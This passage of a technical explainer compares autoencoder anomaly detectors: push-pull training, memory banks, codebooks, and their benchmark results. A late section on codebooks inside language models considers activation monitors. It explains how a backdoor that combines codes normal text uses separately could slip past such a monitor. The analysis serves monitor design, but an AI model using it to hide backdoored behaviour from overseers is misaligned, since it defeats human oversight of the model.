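Yong and Brintrup suggest several reasons why their networks didn't learn to copy their inputs. The networks are highly nonlinear, so copying isn't easy for them to represent, and the training procedure favours some solutions over others. Earlier researchers had also found that very large autoencoders sometimes memorise, returning the closest training example instead of the input. This would be ideal for anomaly detection, because the network would return a normal example when given an anomaly. Yong and Brintrup say only that memorisation may be linked to their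 results, and they have no proof that such networks never learn to copy.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Cai and colleagues also tried codes of up to 1,024 numbers on RSNA, as large as the layer before the code, and the network still didn't copy everything. Its error was lowest on the training images, higher on new normal images and highest on abnormal ones. Removing the bottleneck makes copying possible, but the network may not learn to do it.

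An autoencoder with a wide bottleneck can copy some abnormal inputs almost as well as normal ones. Yamaç and colleagues trained an autoencoder on sharp photographs with a code 75% as large as the image, then tested it on photographs spoiled by noise, blur, rain or water. They measured the quality of the copy in decibels, where higher is better. The network scored 63.0 on sharp images and 62.7 on the most heavily blurred versions of the same images, so it copied both almost perfectly. It scored only 26.5 on noisy images and ranked all of them as more abnormal than the clean ones. Even so, its average AUROC over 16 tests was 0.504, which is about chance.

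The anomalies also differed. A lesion is a small addition to an otherwise healthy scan, and a code with spare capacity can store it along with the rest. A narrower code forces the network to leave something out, and the lesion is likely to be left out because the training data contained nothing like it. With house numbers, the whole image is different, and it is often simpler than a normal photograph. A narrow autoencoder loses fine detail, so its error may be higher on a detailed normal photograph than on a plain digit.

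Yamaç and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in a large pretrained variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose code is random during training. Its reconstructions scored 27.6 decibels on sharp images and 37.0 on heavily blurred ones. Because it reconstructed the blurred images much better, its AUROC was only 0.035. Skip connections let detail bypass the code, which would remove this disadvantage for detailed normal images. This may be why they helped with house numbers and hurt when the normal data were simple pictures of clothing, but Yong and Brintrup did not test this explanation.

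The best width therefore depends on which anomalies appear. Both teams could find the best width because they had labelled anomalies to test on. Someone with only normal data can check that a code is large enough to reconstruct that data, but can't tell whether it is too large.

### The union, the join and the meet

The geometry that Yamaç and colleagues use to explain join blindness also applies to codes that are too small. Suppose each kind of normal data lies on its own line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. The join is the smallest flat space that contains all of these spaces. The union contains every point that belongs to at least one of them, so it is exactly the set of normal points. The meet contains only the points that they all share.

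If some normal data points lie on the x-axis of a plane and the rest lie on the y-axis, the union is the pair of axes, the join is the whole plane and the meet is the origin. The point (3, 3) is an anomaly because it lies on neither axis.

A linear autoencoder with a two-number code has join blindness and copies the anomaly (3, 3) exactly. With a one-number code, it can output only points on a single line. If that line is the x-axis, it rebuilds the normal point (0, 3) as (0, 0) and the anomaly (3, 3) as (3, 0), each with a squared error of 9. The table gives squared errors for these networks and for an ideal nonlinear network that can output only points on the two axes.

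| Input | In truth | Two-number linear code | One-number linear code | Ideal nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | normal | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | anomaly | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The linear network can't reliably detect the anomaly at any code size. With a two-number code it also reconstructs the anomaly, and with a one-number code it fails to reconstruct half of the normal data. When Yamaç and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data of this type, the linear ones had AUROCs of 0.456 with two numbers and 0.422 with one. A ReLU network with a two-number code learned something close to the union and had an AUROC of 1.000.

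They also prove that the union is the best possible range for a network that reconstructs every normal point exactly and maps every other input to the nearest point in its range. The range must contain the union, and adding other points can only lower the reconstruction error of some anomalies.

A network with too little capacity tends to keep what all kinds of normal data share, which Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. Suppose ten equally common kinds of normal data all vary along one shared direction with a variance of 1. Each kind also varies along its own direction, at right angles to the rest, with a variance of 9. Only a tenth of the examples vary along any one of these private directions, so its variance in the combined data is 0.9. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps the shared direction. Everything that distinguishes the ten kinds becomes reconstruction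 error, and normal examples with strong features specific to their kind cause false positives.

In general, the linear autoencoder keeps shared directions ahead of private ones when the shared variance is greater than the private variance divided by the number of kinds of normal data. Adding kinds makes this condition easier to satisfy, and it also enlarges the join if the new kinds bring new directions. Variety in normal data therefore makes both failures more likely. This fits the rise and fall in Cai and colleagues' table of code sizes, although nobody has measured the join or the meet of chest X-rays.

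### Training on altered inputs

A network can learn a narrower range if training includes inputs that it should not reproduce. Real anomalies aren't available, so researchers alter normal examples to make substitutes, known as pseudo-anomalies. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, did this for surveillance video. Most of the time they trained an autoencoder in the usual way, on clips of 16 frames. With a probability of 20% they altered the clip first, but still measured the error against the original clip:

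error = ‖output for the altered clip − original clip‖²

The network could not reduce this error by copying its input. It had to undo the alteration.

Astrid and colleagues altered the training inputs in two ways. They either pasted a moving patch from an unrelated photograph over the scene, to stand in for an unfamiliar object, or skipped frames so that people appeared to move too fast. On Ped2, a video dataset of a pedestrian walkway, the AUROC was 0.925 with ordinary training, 0.948 with patches and 0.965 with skipped frames. Both alterations also helped on two other video datasets, and both did better than a detector with a memory bank. In one video someone tossed a backpack into the air, and the network trained with patches reconstructed the scene without the backpack.

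Each network tended to miss anomalies that didn't resemble the alterations it was trained on. The network trained with patches had trouble with a skateboarder because the board was almost invisible and speed was the only obvious sign. A person pushing a stroller at walking pace was difficult for the network trained on skipped frames, since the object was unusual but the movement wasn't. Neither network did well on a very thin bicycle.

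You et al. use a related technique, feature jittering, which adds noise to the inputs and trains the network to recover the clean version. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) uses learned noise instead of patches or skipped frames, which avoids strong assumptions about what anomalies look like. The noise is still added to normal examples, so its usefulness depends on whether real anomalies resemble those altered examples.

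All these methods give the network the correct output for an altered input. *Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection* (2021) instead trains the network to increase its reconstruction error on fake anomalies. This directly penalises copying them, but on its own it doesn't specify what the network should output.

### The push-pull loss

Yamaç and colleagues combine the two ideas. They take a normal example s, add a perturbation e to get s + e, and run the result through the network to get an output ŝ. The push-pull loss is

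‖ŝ − s‖ + max(0, α‖e‖ − ‖ŝ − (s + e)‖)

The left-hand term, called pull, is the distance from the output to the clean example. It is smallest when the network removes the perturbation completely. The right-hand term, called push, penalises an output that is too close to the perturbed input. It is zero once the distance between them reaches α times the size of the perturbation.

On the two axes from the earlier example, if the normal point is (3, 0) and the perturbation is (0, 3), the network receives (3, 3). With α = 1, a network that copies its input has a pull of 3 and a push of 3, for a loss of 6. A network that removes most of the perturbation and outputs (3, 1) has a pull of 1 and a push of 1, for a loss of 2. A network that outputs (3, 0) has a loss of zero.

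With α set to 2, even the correct output (3, 0) leaves a push of 3, because it is 3 units from the input and the required distance is 6. An output of (3, −3) would reduce the push to zero but have a pull of 3, so the total would be the same. Yamaç and colleagues show that a margin above 1 can be fully satisfied only when the normal examples lie slightly off the ideal union, as noisy data do. They still got their best results with α at 2 or 3, and larger values made little further difference. They attribute this to the push already being active for nearly every training pair at those values, and raising α further doesn't change the direction in which the push moves the weights.

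The complete training objective also includes the ordinary reconstruction error on unperturbed examples, which keeps the network accurate on normal data. It can also include a penalty that encourages sparse codes. Setting α to 0 removes the push and leaves a denoising autoencoder much like the method of Astrid and colleagues, so the effect of the push can be measured separately.

### A second autoencoder inside the first one's code

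The first autoencoder still reconstructs some anomalies because its range includes part of the join. Yamaç and colleagues therefore freeze it and train a second autoencoder on its codes. The first encoder turns an input into a code, the second autoencoder reconstructs that code, and the first decoder turns the result into an output. During training they perturb the codes or the inputs and apply the push-pull loss again, so the second autoencoder learns to preserve normal codes and correct others.

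In some tests, Yamaç and colleagues made the second autoencoder's code larger than the code it receives, to avoid losing features of any kind of normal data. The push-pull loss is essential in this setup because such an autoencoder, if trained only to reconstruct, can take the identity shortcut of passing every code through unchanged, and so add nothing.

They tested the method on their copy of Bouman and Heskes's network for the digits 4, 5 and 7. They enlarged its code from two numbers to nine before adding the other changes. The second autoencoder had a code of 60 numbers.

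| Configuration | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, second autoencoder trained only to reconstruct | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code, denoising only | 0.895 |
| Nine-number code, push-pull | 0.897 |
| Push-pull and second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| The same with sparse codes | 0.928 |
| The same with sparse codes and masked inputs | 0.929 |

Enlarging the code produced the largest gain, 0.027, which suggests that a code of two numbers was too small for three digits. Push-pull on its own added 0.004, less than the typical variation between runs with different random seeds. It became useful with a second autoencoder, and the sparsity penalty then added another 0.019.

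The benefit of the second autoencoder also depended heavily on whether the digit 1 was an anomaly. When the anomalies were 1, 3 and 7, it raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816. When the normal digits were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, the AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922. A 1 is made of strokes that other digits also contain, so the first autoencoder rebuilds it easily.

Yamaç and colleagues returned to 4, 5 and 7 to see which digits each stage detected. They set one threshold on the error of the final image and another on the change that the second autoencoder made to the code, together allowing 5% false positives. The image error caught 87.6% of the 8s but 12.3% of the 1s, while the change in the code caught 12.4% of the 8s and 57.6% of the 1s. Many of the 1s came out looking like 7s. The researchers infer that the first autoencoder had already removed what was unusual about an 8, leaving a code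 like that of a 5, but had left something in the code of a 1 for the second autoencoder to correct.

For 87% of the 9s, neither score detected an anomaly. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to pixel distance, which is small between some anomalies and normal data. If a 9 differs from a 4 by only a few pixels, its error will be low even if the network outputs a 4.

The method also makes unfamiliar codes harder to tell apart from normal ones, because the second autoencoder pulls them towards the normal codes. Yamaç and colleagues predicted this movement and found it in all 16 configurations that they trained with push-pull. A detector that measures distances between the corrected codes could therefore get worse at finding anomalies, even as reconstruction error gets better at finding the same ones.

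### Results on standard benchmarks

Yamaç and colleagues also ran the method on four image datasets and on Arrhythmia, a table of heart measurements. For the image datasets, they treated one class at a time as normal and the others as anomalies, and reported AUROCs. For Arrhythmia, they reported the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

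| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Pull only | Push-pull | With second autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.689 |
| Arrhythmia (F1) | 0.608 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.708 |

Training on perturbed inputs helped on every dataset. On digits and clothing, most of the gain came from the pull alone, while on CIFAR-10 and Arrhythmia the push contributed more. The second autoencoder made little difference except on Arrhythmia. This is reasonable because the image tests used only one class of normal data at a time.

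On CIFAR-10 and Arrhythmia, the full method beat the strongest published alternative in Yamaç and colleagues' comparison, which scored 0.696 and 0.600. On CIFAR-100, it scored well below two methods that learn from transformed images, which scored 0.787 and 0.788. Photographs of one category can differ in almost every pixel, so pixel-based error is a poor measure of whether an image belongs to that category. Training used only normal examples, but Yamaç and colleagues chose α and when to stop training using validation data that included labelled anomalies. A user without labels might get somewhat worse results.

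The largest improvement was on the spoiled photographs, where the plain autoencoder had copied most kinds of damage along with the picture. Push-pull raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929, and the second autoencoder raised it to 0.941. The training perturbations were artificial blur, sensor noise, resizing and compression, but the AUROC also rose for rain (0.440 to 0.958) and underwater images (0.295 to 0.985), which were not among them.

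These results may not show protection against anomalies quite unlike the perturbations, because the normal and anomalous images also differed in other ways. For rain and underwater images, the normal examples were crops from a different collection of very high-resolution photographs, which contain finer detail. A detector trained against blur could separate the two collections by sharpness alone. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that differences in content and resolution may affect these results, and one test suggests that they do. On a set of motion-blurred photographs, push-pull scored 0.947 against sharp versions of the same scenes and 0.998 against the high-resolution crops.

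### Anomalies that the perturbations do not reach

The mathematical guarantee for push-pull covers only the perturbed inputs used in training. If the loss on one of them is small, the network reproduces that input badly, as intended. Away from these inputs, the network's range may still extend into the join. Yamaç and colleagues state this limit and note that removing join blindness everywhere would require perturbations that cover the whole join outside the normal data.

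The kind of perturbation therefore matters more than its size. For the data on the two axes, moving (3, 0) to (3, 3) trains the network against a mixture of two kinds of normal example. If the same data lie in three-dimensional space, moving (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 3) adds a direction that no normal example uses, which even a linear autoencoder already detects. In high dimensions, most random noise is of this second kind, because normal data usually occupy only a small share of the directions.

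Extrapolation is harder to cover with perturbed inputs. Altering one pressure gauge's reading at a time would train an autoencoder to reject readings that disagree, which the original detector already caught, but would give it no examples like 50 and 50 bar. Someone would have to add examples in which both readings rise together past 10 bar, and to do that they would need to know in advance that excess pressure is one of the anomalies to look for.

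## Memory banks and codebooks of normal patterns

Training on altered inputs protects a detector only against anomalies that resemble the alterations. Another approach limits what the decoder can receive. The network learns a set of typical normal codes during training and builds every later reconstruction from them, so the reconstruction of an abnormal input should look normal and have a high error. The network can blend several stored codes if it uses a memory bank, but must pick the nearest one if it uses a codebook.

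### How a memory-augmented autoencoder rebuilds a code

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the memory-augmented autoencoder. Its memory contains N items, m₁ to m_N, each a vector of the same length as the code. The encoder computes a code z as usual, but the network uses z only as a query to look up similar items in the memory, and never passes it to the decoder.

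It compares z with every item by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A formula called the softmax turns the similarities into weights:

wᵢ = exp(cos(z, mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, mⱼ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Because a cosine can't leave the range from −1 to 1, the largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. With 2,000 items, the result would therefore be a blend of all 2,000, and Gong and colleagues worried that a complicated blend of many small contributions could reproduce an anomaly. They set every weight that doesn't exceed a threshold λ to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1. They recommend a λ between 1/N and 3/N. The decoder then receives the rebuilt code

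ẑ = Σ ŵᵢ mᵢ

where ŵᵢ are the weights that remain. The training objective adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + 0.0002 · (−Σ ŵᵢ log ŵᵢ)

The sum in brackets is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one item has all the weight and highest when all the items share it equally, so the penalty favours using few items.

Training adjusts the memory items along with the encoder and decoder, and the items stay fixed afterwards. Because the decoder has to reconstruct normal data from only a few items at a time, the items come to resemble typical encodings of that data. When Gong and colleagues trained a network on handwritten 5s and gave it a 9, it returned a similarly shaped 5.

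This design prevents the worst kind of extrapolation, in which a network reproduces inputs arbitrarily far from its training data, as a linear autoencoder can. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the rebuilt code always lies in the convex hull of the items, the smallest region without dents that contains them all (a triangle for three items). A limited region of codes gives a limited range of outputs. If the gauge autoencoder had a memory of codes between 0 and 10, it could rebuild the dangerous pressure of 50 and 50 bar as 10 and 10 at most, with an error of at least 1,600. This guarantee doesn't hold if skip connections carry information around the memory.

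### Results with and without the memory

Gong and colleagues tested the method on images, surveillance video and network traffic. They compared it with the same autoencoder without a memory, and with a version that had the memory but neither the threshold nor the sparsity penalty. The table reports AUROCs, except in the last row, which gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Memory without sparsity | Full method |
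|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Ped2 (video) | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Avenue (video) | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |
| KDDCUP (network traffic, F1) | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.964 |

For the images, Gong and colleagues treated one class at a time as normal and used a memory of 100 items for digits and 500 for photographs. For video, they used 2,000 items, each describing a small area of a 16-frame clip. Attacks make up 80% of the records in the network data, so the researchers treated attacks as normal.

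The full method beat the plain autoencoder on every dataset, usually by 0.01 to 0.04. On digits, the best of five other methods was a variational autoencoder, which scored 0.964. On the three video datasets, a method that predicts the next frame scored 0.954, 0.849 and 0.728, beating the memory method each time, but it used several techniques designed for video. On CIFAR-10, even the full method scored below the 0.690 that Yamaç and colleagues got from a plain autoencoder, so other details of the network probably matter more there than the memory.

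In further tests on Ped2, a plain autoencoder with a penalty for large codes and no memory reached 0.929, about the same as the memory without sparsity. This much simpler change therefore gave half of the total gain. Adding only the entropy penalty to the memory gave 0.932, only the threshold 0.937, and both 0.941.

### A blend that passes through the memory unchanged

Suppose a memory has 100 items, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. One represents a typical image of a 0 and another a typical image of a 1. An abnormal image has a code exactly halfway between these two items. The code's cosine similarity is 0.71 with each of them and 0 with the other 98. The softmax therefore gives the two items weights of 0.0199 each and the others 0.0098 each.

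A threshold of 1/N, which is 0.01 here, removes the 98 small weights, and rescaling raises the remaining two to 0.5 each. The rebuilt code is then halfway between the two items, exactly where the original code was, so the decoder receives what it would have received in a plain autoencoder. If the decoder turns this code into a blend of a 0 and a 1, like the one that Bouman and Heskes found in their digit experiment, the detector will miss the anomaly. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because it acts only during training and only on normal inputs.

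A higher threshold might block the blend. A threshold of 0.02 would set all 100 of the blend's weights to zero, while a code identical to one of the items would keep its weight of 0.027 on that item. But it would also zero every weight for any normal code more than about 45 degrees from every item, leaving nothing to decode. Blocking blends this way therefore requires enough items that every normal code is close to at least one.

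Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Vector Quantized Transformer for Multi-class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, make the same objection in general terms. The items are separate points, but averaging them creates a continuous space of codes again, and some of those codes may decode to anomalies.

### MEMGAN and the convex hull

One response is to make sure that every blend decodes to something normal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Memory Augmented Generative Adversarial Networks for Anomaly Detection* with a network called MEMGAN, which blends memory items at random and decodes the blends into images. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell pairs of generated images and their codes from pairs of real images and their codes, while the encoder and decoder learn to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable. The training objective also penalises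 reconstruction error and the distance between a normal image's code and the rebuilt version of that code.

Yang and colleagues prove that if training reaches its optimum and the memory is large enough, the codes of normal data fill a convex region whose corners are the memory items. They argue that the codes of abnormal inputs lie outside this region. Since the decoder only receives codes from inside it, an anomaly's code has to change before decoding, which leads to a high reconstruction error.

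The theorem describes only the codes of normal data. The network never trains on anomalies, so the encoder could give an anomaly a code inside the region. The evidence that abnormal codes lie outside it comes from plots of encoded digits reduced to two dimensions. In these plots, the memory items enclose most of the normal codes and separate them from the abnormal ones, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the plotting method distorts the geometry too much for strong conclusions.

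The theorem supports a better argument, which doesn't depend on where the abnormal codes lie. At the optimum, every blend of memory items decodes to an image that the discriminator can't distinguish from a normal one. An anomaly would therefore be reconstructed as a normal image, with nonzero error, even if its code was inside the region, such as halfway between two items.

This optimum may be impossible to reach when the normal data form separate groups. The convex region is connected, and a decoder's output changes gradually as the code changes, so somewhere between a code for a 0 and a code for a 1, the decoder must produce images that are neither. Yang and colleagues trained on one class at a time, which avoids the most obvious case of this problem.

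On digits, MEMGAN's average AUROC was about 0.96, compared with 0.952 for the memory-augmented autoencoder and 0.897 for a plain convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, MEMGAN scored 0.648, the same as Deep SVDD. The memory-augmented autoencoder averaged 0.565 in this comparison and did worse than guessing when the normal class was cars (0.362, against 0.525 for MEMGAN), trucks (0.381, against 0.656) or horses (0.459, against 0.525). A memory of normal patterns doesn't guarantee that anomalies get higher errors than normal images, especially when the normal images are varied and detailed.

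### Does a memory make normal data harder to rebuild?

In *Memory-Augmented Dual-Decoder Networks for Multi-Class Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Xing, Xiao and colleagues (2025) object that memory banks and codebooks make complicated normal images harder to reconstruct. A fine texture may have no good match among the stored patterns, so the detector flags it. Too narrow a bottleneck causes the same problem.

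Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so two normal codes that point in the same direction but differ in strength retrieve the same blend of memory items and produce identical reconstructions. The encoder can avoid this only by learning to represent differences in strength as differences in direction.

It is less clear how much memories worsen the reconstruction of normal data in practice. Xing and colleagues support their objection with a histogram in which some normal regions have surprisingly high errors, but the histogram comes from ViTAD, a transformer network that they don't describe as using a memory or a codebook. It therefore shows that the problem exists, but not that memories make it worse. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, adding a sparse memory always raised the AUROC, so the benefit on anomalies must have outweighed any harm on normal data. The only drop in AUROC in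 their table, on ShanghaiTech with a non-sparse memory, could come from worse reconstruction of normal scenes or from better reconstruction of abnormal ones.

Xing and colleagues keep the memory and add another decoder that bypasses it. They train on normal images with artificial defects added. The decoder behind the memory learns to restore the normal image, and the other learns to reproduce the defect. At test time, a large difference between the two outputs indicates an anomaly. If both decoders are equally bad at some fine texture, their errors should be similar and the difference small, which would avoid a false alarm. This reasoning works for errors caused by the decoders' limited capacity, but an error caused by the memory affects only one output, so it would still show up as a difference. They report an average improvement of 3.6% over earlier methods on MVTec AD, a standard set of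 photographs of industrial products.

### Replacing each code with its nearest entry

Vector quantization doesn't allow blends at all. The network has a codebook of K entries, e₁ to e_K, and replaces each code h with the entry that minimises the squared distance

‖h − eⱼ‖²

A code even slightly closer to the entry for a 0 than to the entry for a 1 becomes the entry for a 0, so the decoder never receives anything in between.

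Choosing the nearest entry makes training harder. A small change in h usually leaves the choice and the output the same, so the output provides no information about how to improve the encoder. The usual solution is to compute how the decoder's input should change and apply the same change to the encoder's output, as if quantization hadn't happened.

The objective also contains two terms that keep codes and entries close together:

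‖sg(h) − e‖² + β‖h − sg(e)‖²

Here e is the chosen entry, β is a constant, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The left-hand term moves the entry towards the encoder outputs assigned to it. The right-hand term keeps the encoder's output near its entry, so that the output doesn't switch entries too often. Part of the codebook may still fall out of use during training, a problem called codebook collapse, which leaves the network fewer patterns to rebuild normal data from.

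Rounding codes to the nearest entry adds error to normal inputs. With a codebook of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, the gauge autoencoder rebuilds 50 and 50 bar as 10 and 10 and catches the overpressure. But it rebuilds the normal readings 2.5 and 2.5 as 2 and 2 or as 3 and 3, with an error of 0.25, above the old threshold of 0.2. Either these readings cause false alarms or the threshold has to rise, which makes the detector miss more cases in which the gauges disagree slightly. Entries half a bar apart would reduce the largest rounding error to 0.0625. More entries do no harm here because every pressure between 0 and 10 bar is normal.

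### The hierarchical vector quantized transformer

Lu and colleagues built their detector for settings where one network has to inspect many kinds of product, which makes the identity shortcut a particular risk. A pretrained image network, EfficientNet, first turns each photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of feature vectors, and the detector learns to reconstruct those vectors rather than the pixels.

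The vectors pass through four transformer layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. At the top layer, the network replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 codes in a codebook. It then chooses codes for each of the other layers by combining that layer's features with the top layer's codes, so the choice of fine detail depends on the overall content. The decoder rebuilds the original features by looking up information in the chosen codes. Each kind of product has its own codebooks and final reconstruction network, and a classifier selects which to use.

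The anomaly score combines the usual reconstruction error with a measure of how far the image's features are from the codebook entries. This measure uses optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

On MVTec AD, which has 15 kinds of product, Lu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time:

| Version | AUROC |
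|---|---|
| No codebook | 0.705 |
| One codebook layer | 0.962 |
| Codebooks at several layers | 0.971 |
| With separate codebooks and reconstruction networks per product | 0.976 |
| Full method, with optimal transport | 0.980 |

The codebook accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without one, the transformer reconstructed normal and abnormal features almost equally well. When the choice of codes in each layer did not depend on the top layer, the AUROC was 0.949. Codebook size mattered less, as the AUROC was 0.970 with 256 entries and 0.971 with 1,024.

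The detector that You and colleagues trained with feature jittering has no codebook and still scored 0.965 on this dataset. The full codebook method also scored higher than that detector on VisA, another set of product photographs (0.932 against 0.919), and on CIFAR-10 with five normal classes at a time (0.878 against 0.872). The codebook method did worse on a few products, including toothbrushes (0.936 against 0.942). The main comparison doesn't include Gong and colleagues' autoencoder, so these results don't directly test whether codebooks are better than blended memories.

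Lu and colleagues also checked that the decoder depends on the codes. When they made it rebuild the centre of a cable from codes for a metal grid, the centre came out looking like a grid. One drawback is that training requires a label for each kind of product. *Toward Long-Tailed Online Anomaly Detection through Class-Agnostic Concepts* (2025) adapts the design by giving each visual concept, instead of each product, its own codebook.

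### Normal parts in an abnormal arrangement

A codebook restricts each code separately, but an image usually has many codes. Suppose a network describes an image with an 8 × 8 grid and picks each of the 64 codes from the same 512 entries. The number of possible combinations is

512⁶⁴ = 2⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷³

A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of codebook entries. For example, if two components on a circuit board have swapped places, every patch of the image may still look normal. Each patch's code then has a close match in the codebook, and the decoder can reconstruct the board with the components still swapped.

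The count shows only that the codes can represent such an anomaly. A decoder that processes the whole grid might still correct an arrangement that was absent from its training data. The encoder can also help if each patch's code reflects its surroundings, because a misplaced component would then have an unusual code. Lu and colleagues' network has both features, since its transformer layers combine information across the grid. Their main results are reported by product, not by type of defect, so they don't show how well the network detects misplaced parts. Text used as a code has the same weakness, since a limited vocabulary can form an enormous number of sentences.

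Attempts to reconstruct normal data more accurately can also make it easier to reconstruct anomalies. *Uni-RCM* (2026) describes residual quantization, which uses several codebooks in turn. It picks the entry in the first codebook nearest to the encoded vector, then the entry in the second nearest to the remaining difference, and so on. With four codebooks of 256 entries, a vector has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes, although the network stores only 1,024 entries. This is much smaller than a large memory bank and reconstructs normal features more accurately. *Uni-RCM* presents quantization as a filter that removes small surface defects because they are fine detail, but each extra codebook restores some fine detail, and the arithmetic doesn't limit this to normal detail.

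### A memory and a codebook on the same radio images

In *Prospecting MeerKAT Continuum Data for Enigmatic Radio Sources*, Ventura, Thorat and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs on images from the MeerKAT radio telescope. The task was to find sources with exotic shapes, such as an X, among ordinary radio galaxies. They trained on about 13,800 unlabelled images and tested on 58 exotic and 58 typical ones, repeating this 35 times with different typical images.

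| Network | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.748 | 0.815 |
| Codebook | 0.804 | 0.880 |
| Memory bank | 0.850 | 0.931 |

F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching exotic sources than to avoiding false alarms. The memory bank had the best F1 and F2 scores, mainly because it missed fewer exotic sources, though its false positive rate was slightly higher.

These scores are less impressive than they look. On a test with equal numbers of exotic and typical sources, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.667 and an F2 of 0.833, which is higher than the plain autoencoder's F2. The three networks had very similar AUROCs, with the codebook's at around 0.87, so the memory bank did better in one part of the range of thresholds but did not rank sources better overall. Ventura and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose each threshold.

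The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the plain autoencoder was the codebook network with quantization turned off, while the memory bank came from a separate implementation. That implementation took several times longer to train, but Gong and colleagues measured almost no extra running time for their own memory bank, so the design may not be why training was slow.

The exotic sources that the codebook network missed were fuzzy and blob-like. A smooth blob is easy to rebuild from patterns that ordinary galaxies also contain, so the codebook doesn't need an entry for anything exotic. The test with equal numbers of exotic and typical sources was much easier than real use. When the codebook network had to find the 58 exotic sources among 2,046 typical ones, its AUROC stayed at 0.87 but its F1 fell to 0.21.

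*COMET* (2026), a detector for time series, combines the two designs. It trains a codebook by vector quantization, then uses the entries as a memory bank when it computes anomaly scores.

### Codebooks inside language models

Lu and colleagues' detector reconstructs EfficientNet's features, so it already reconstructs a neural network's activations. They used it to find defects in photographs, not unusual behaviour by the network itself.

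Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks into language models to make their activations easier to interpret and control. A single entry can't describe everything in an activation, so their method replaces each activation with the sum of the k entries that have the highest cosine similarity to it. Ordinary quantization uses only one entry. In their largest model, with 410 million parameters, they gave each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) a codebook of 10,000 entries.

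The codebooks reduced accuracy on normal text moderately when the whole model was trained to work with them. Accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia articles fell from 50.5% to 46.7% with eight codes per head, and to 48.4% with 64. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.8%, so using eight codes reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size.

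A monitor, however, normally has to read a model's activations without changing the model. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the original model and trained the codebooks only to reproduce its activations, accuracy fell to 28.4%, because the codes had lost much of the information the model uses to process ordinary text. A monitor built this way would probably have large reconstruction errors on normal activations, which would make the additional error from an anomaly harder to notice.

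A codebook monitor should be good at detecting activations that go unusually far in a familiar direction. Each code is either on or off and has a fixed length, so the codebook would rebuild an overly strong activation at ordinary strength. Tamkin and colleagues rescale activations before looking up the codes, so the monitor would have to compare the reconstruction with the activation from before rescaling.

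Unusual combinations of codes would be harder to detect. Eight codes from a codebook of 10,000 can carry only 91 bits of information, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers, but that still allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. If a backdoor activates several codes together that normal text only uses separately, their sum may reproduce the activation well. This is a version of join blindness involving sums of codes instead of sums of directions.

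Tamkin and colleagues used codebooks to interpret and steer language models. For example, turning on eight codes associated with dragons raised the share of generated children's stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%. Codes with such clear meanings could help a person understand why a monitor raised an alarm. But neither these experiments nor the tests on images, video and network traffic measured how well a memory bank or codebook would detect hidden behaviour from a language model's activations.

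### What gets through each design

Suppose a product has a left part and a right part, and an encoder describes each with two numbers. In normal products, the left part has a code near (10, 0) and the right part has a code near (0, 10). Only these two codes are stored. The table compares a plain autoencoder that copies every code, a memory that replaces each part's code with the closest possible blend of the stored codes, and a codebook that replaces it with the nearest stored code. The errors are squared distances summed over both parts.

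| Product | Left part | Right part | Plain | Memory | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, slight variation | (9, 0) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left part too strong | (50, 0) | (0, 10) | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Left part a blend | (5, 5) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Parts swapped | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

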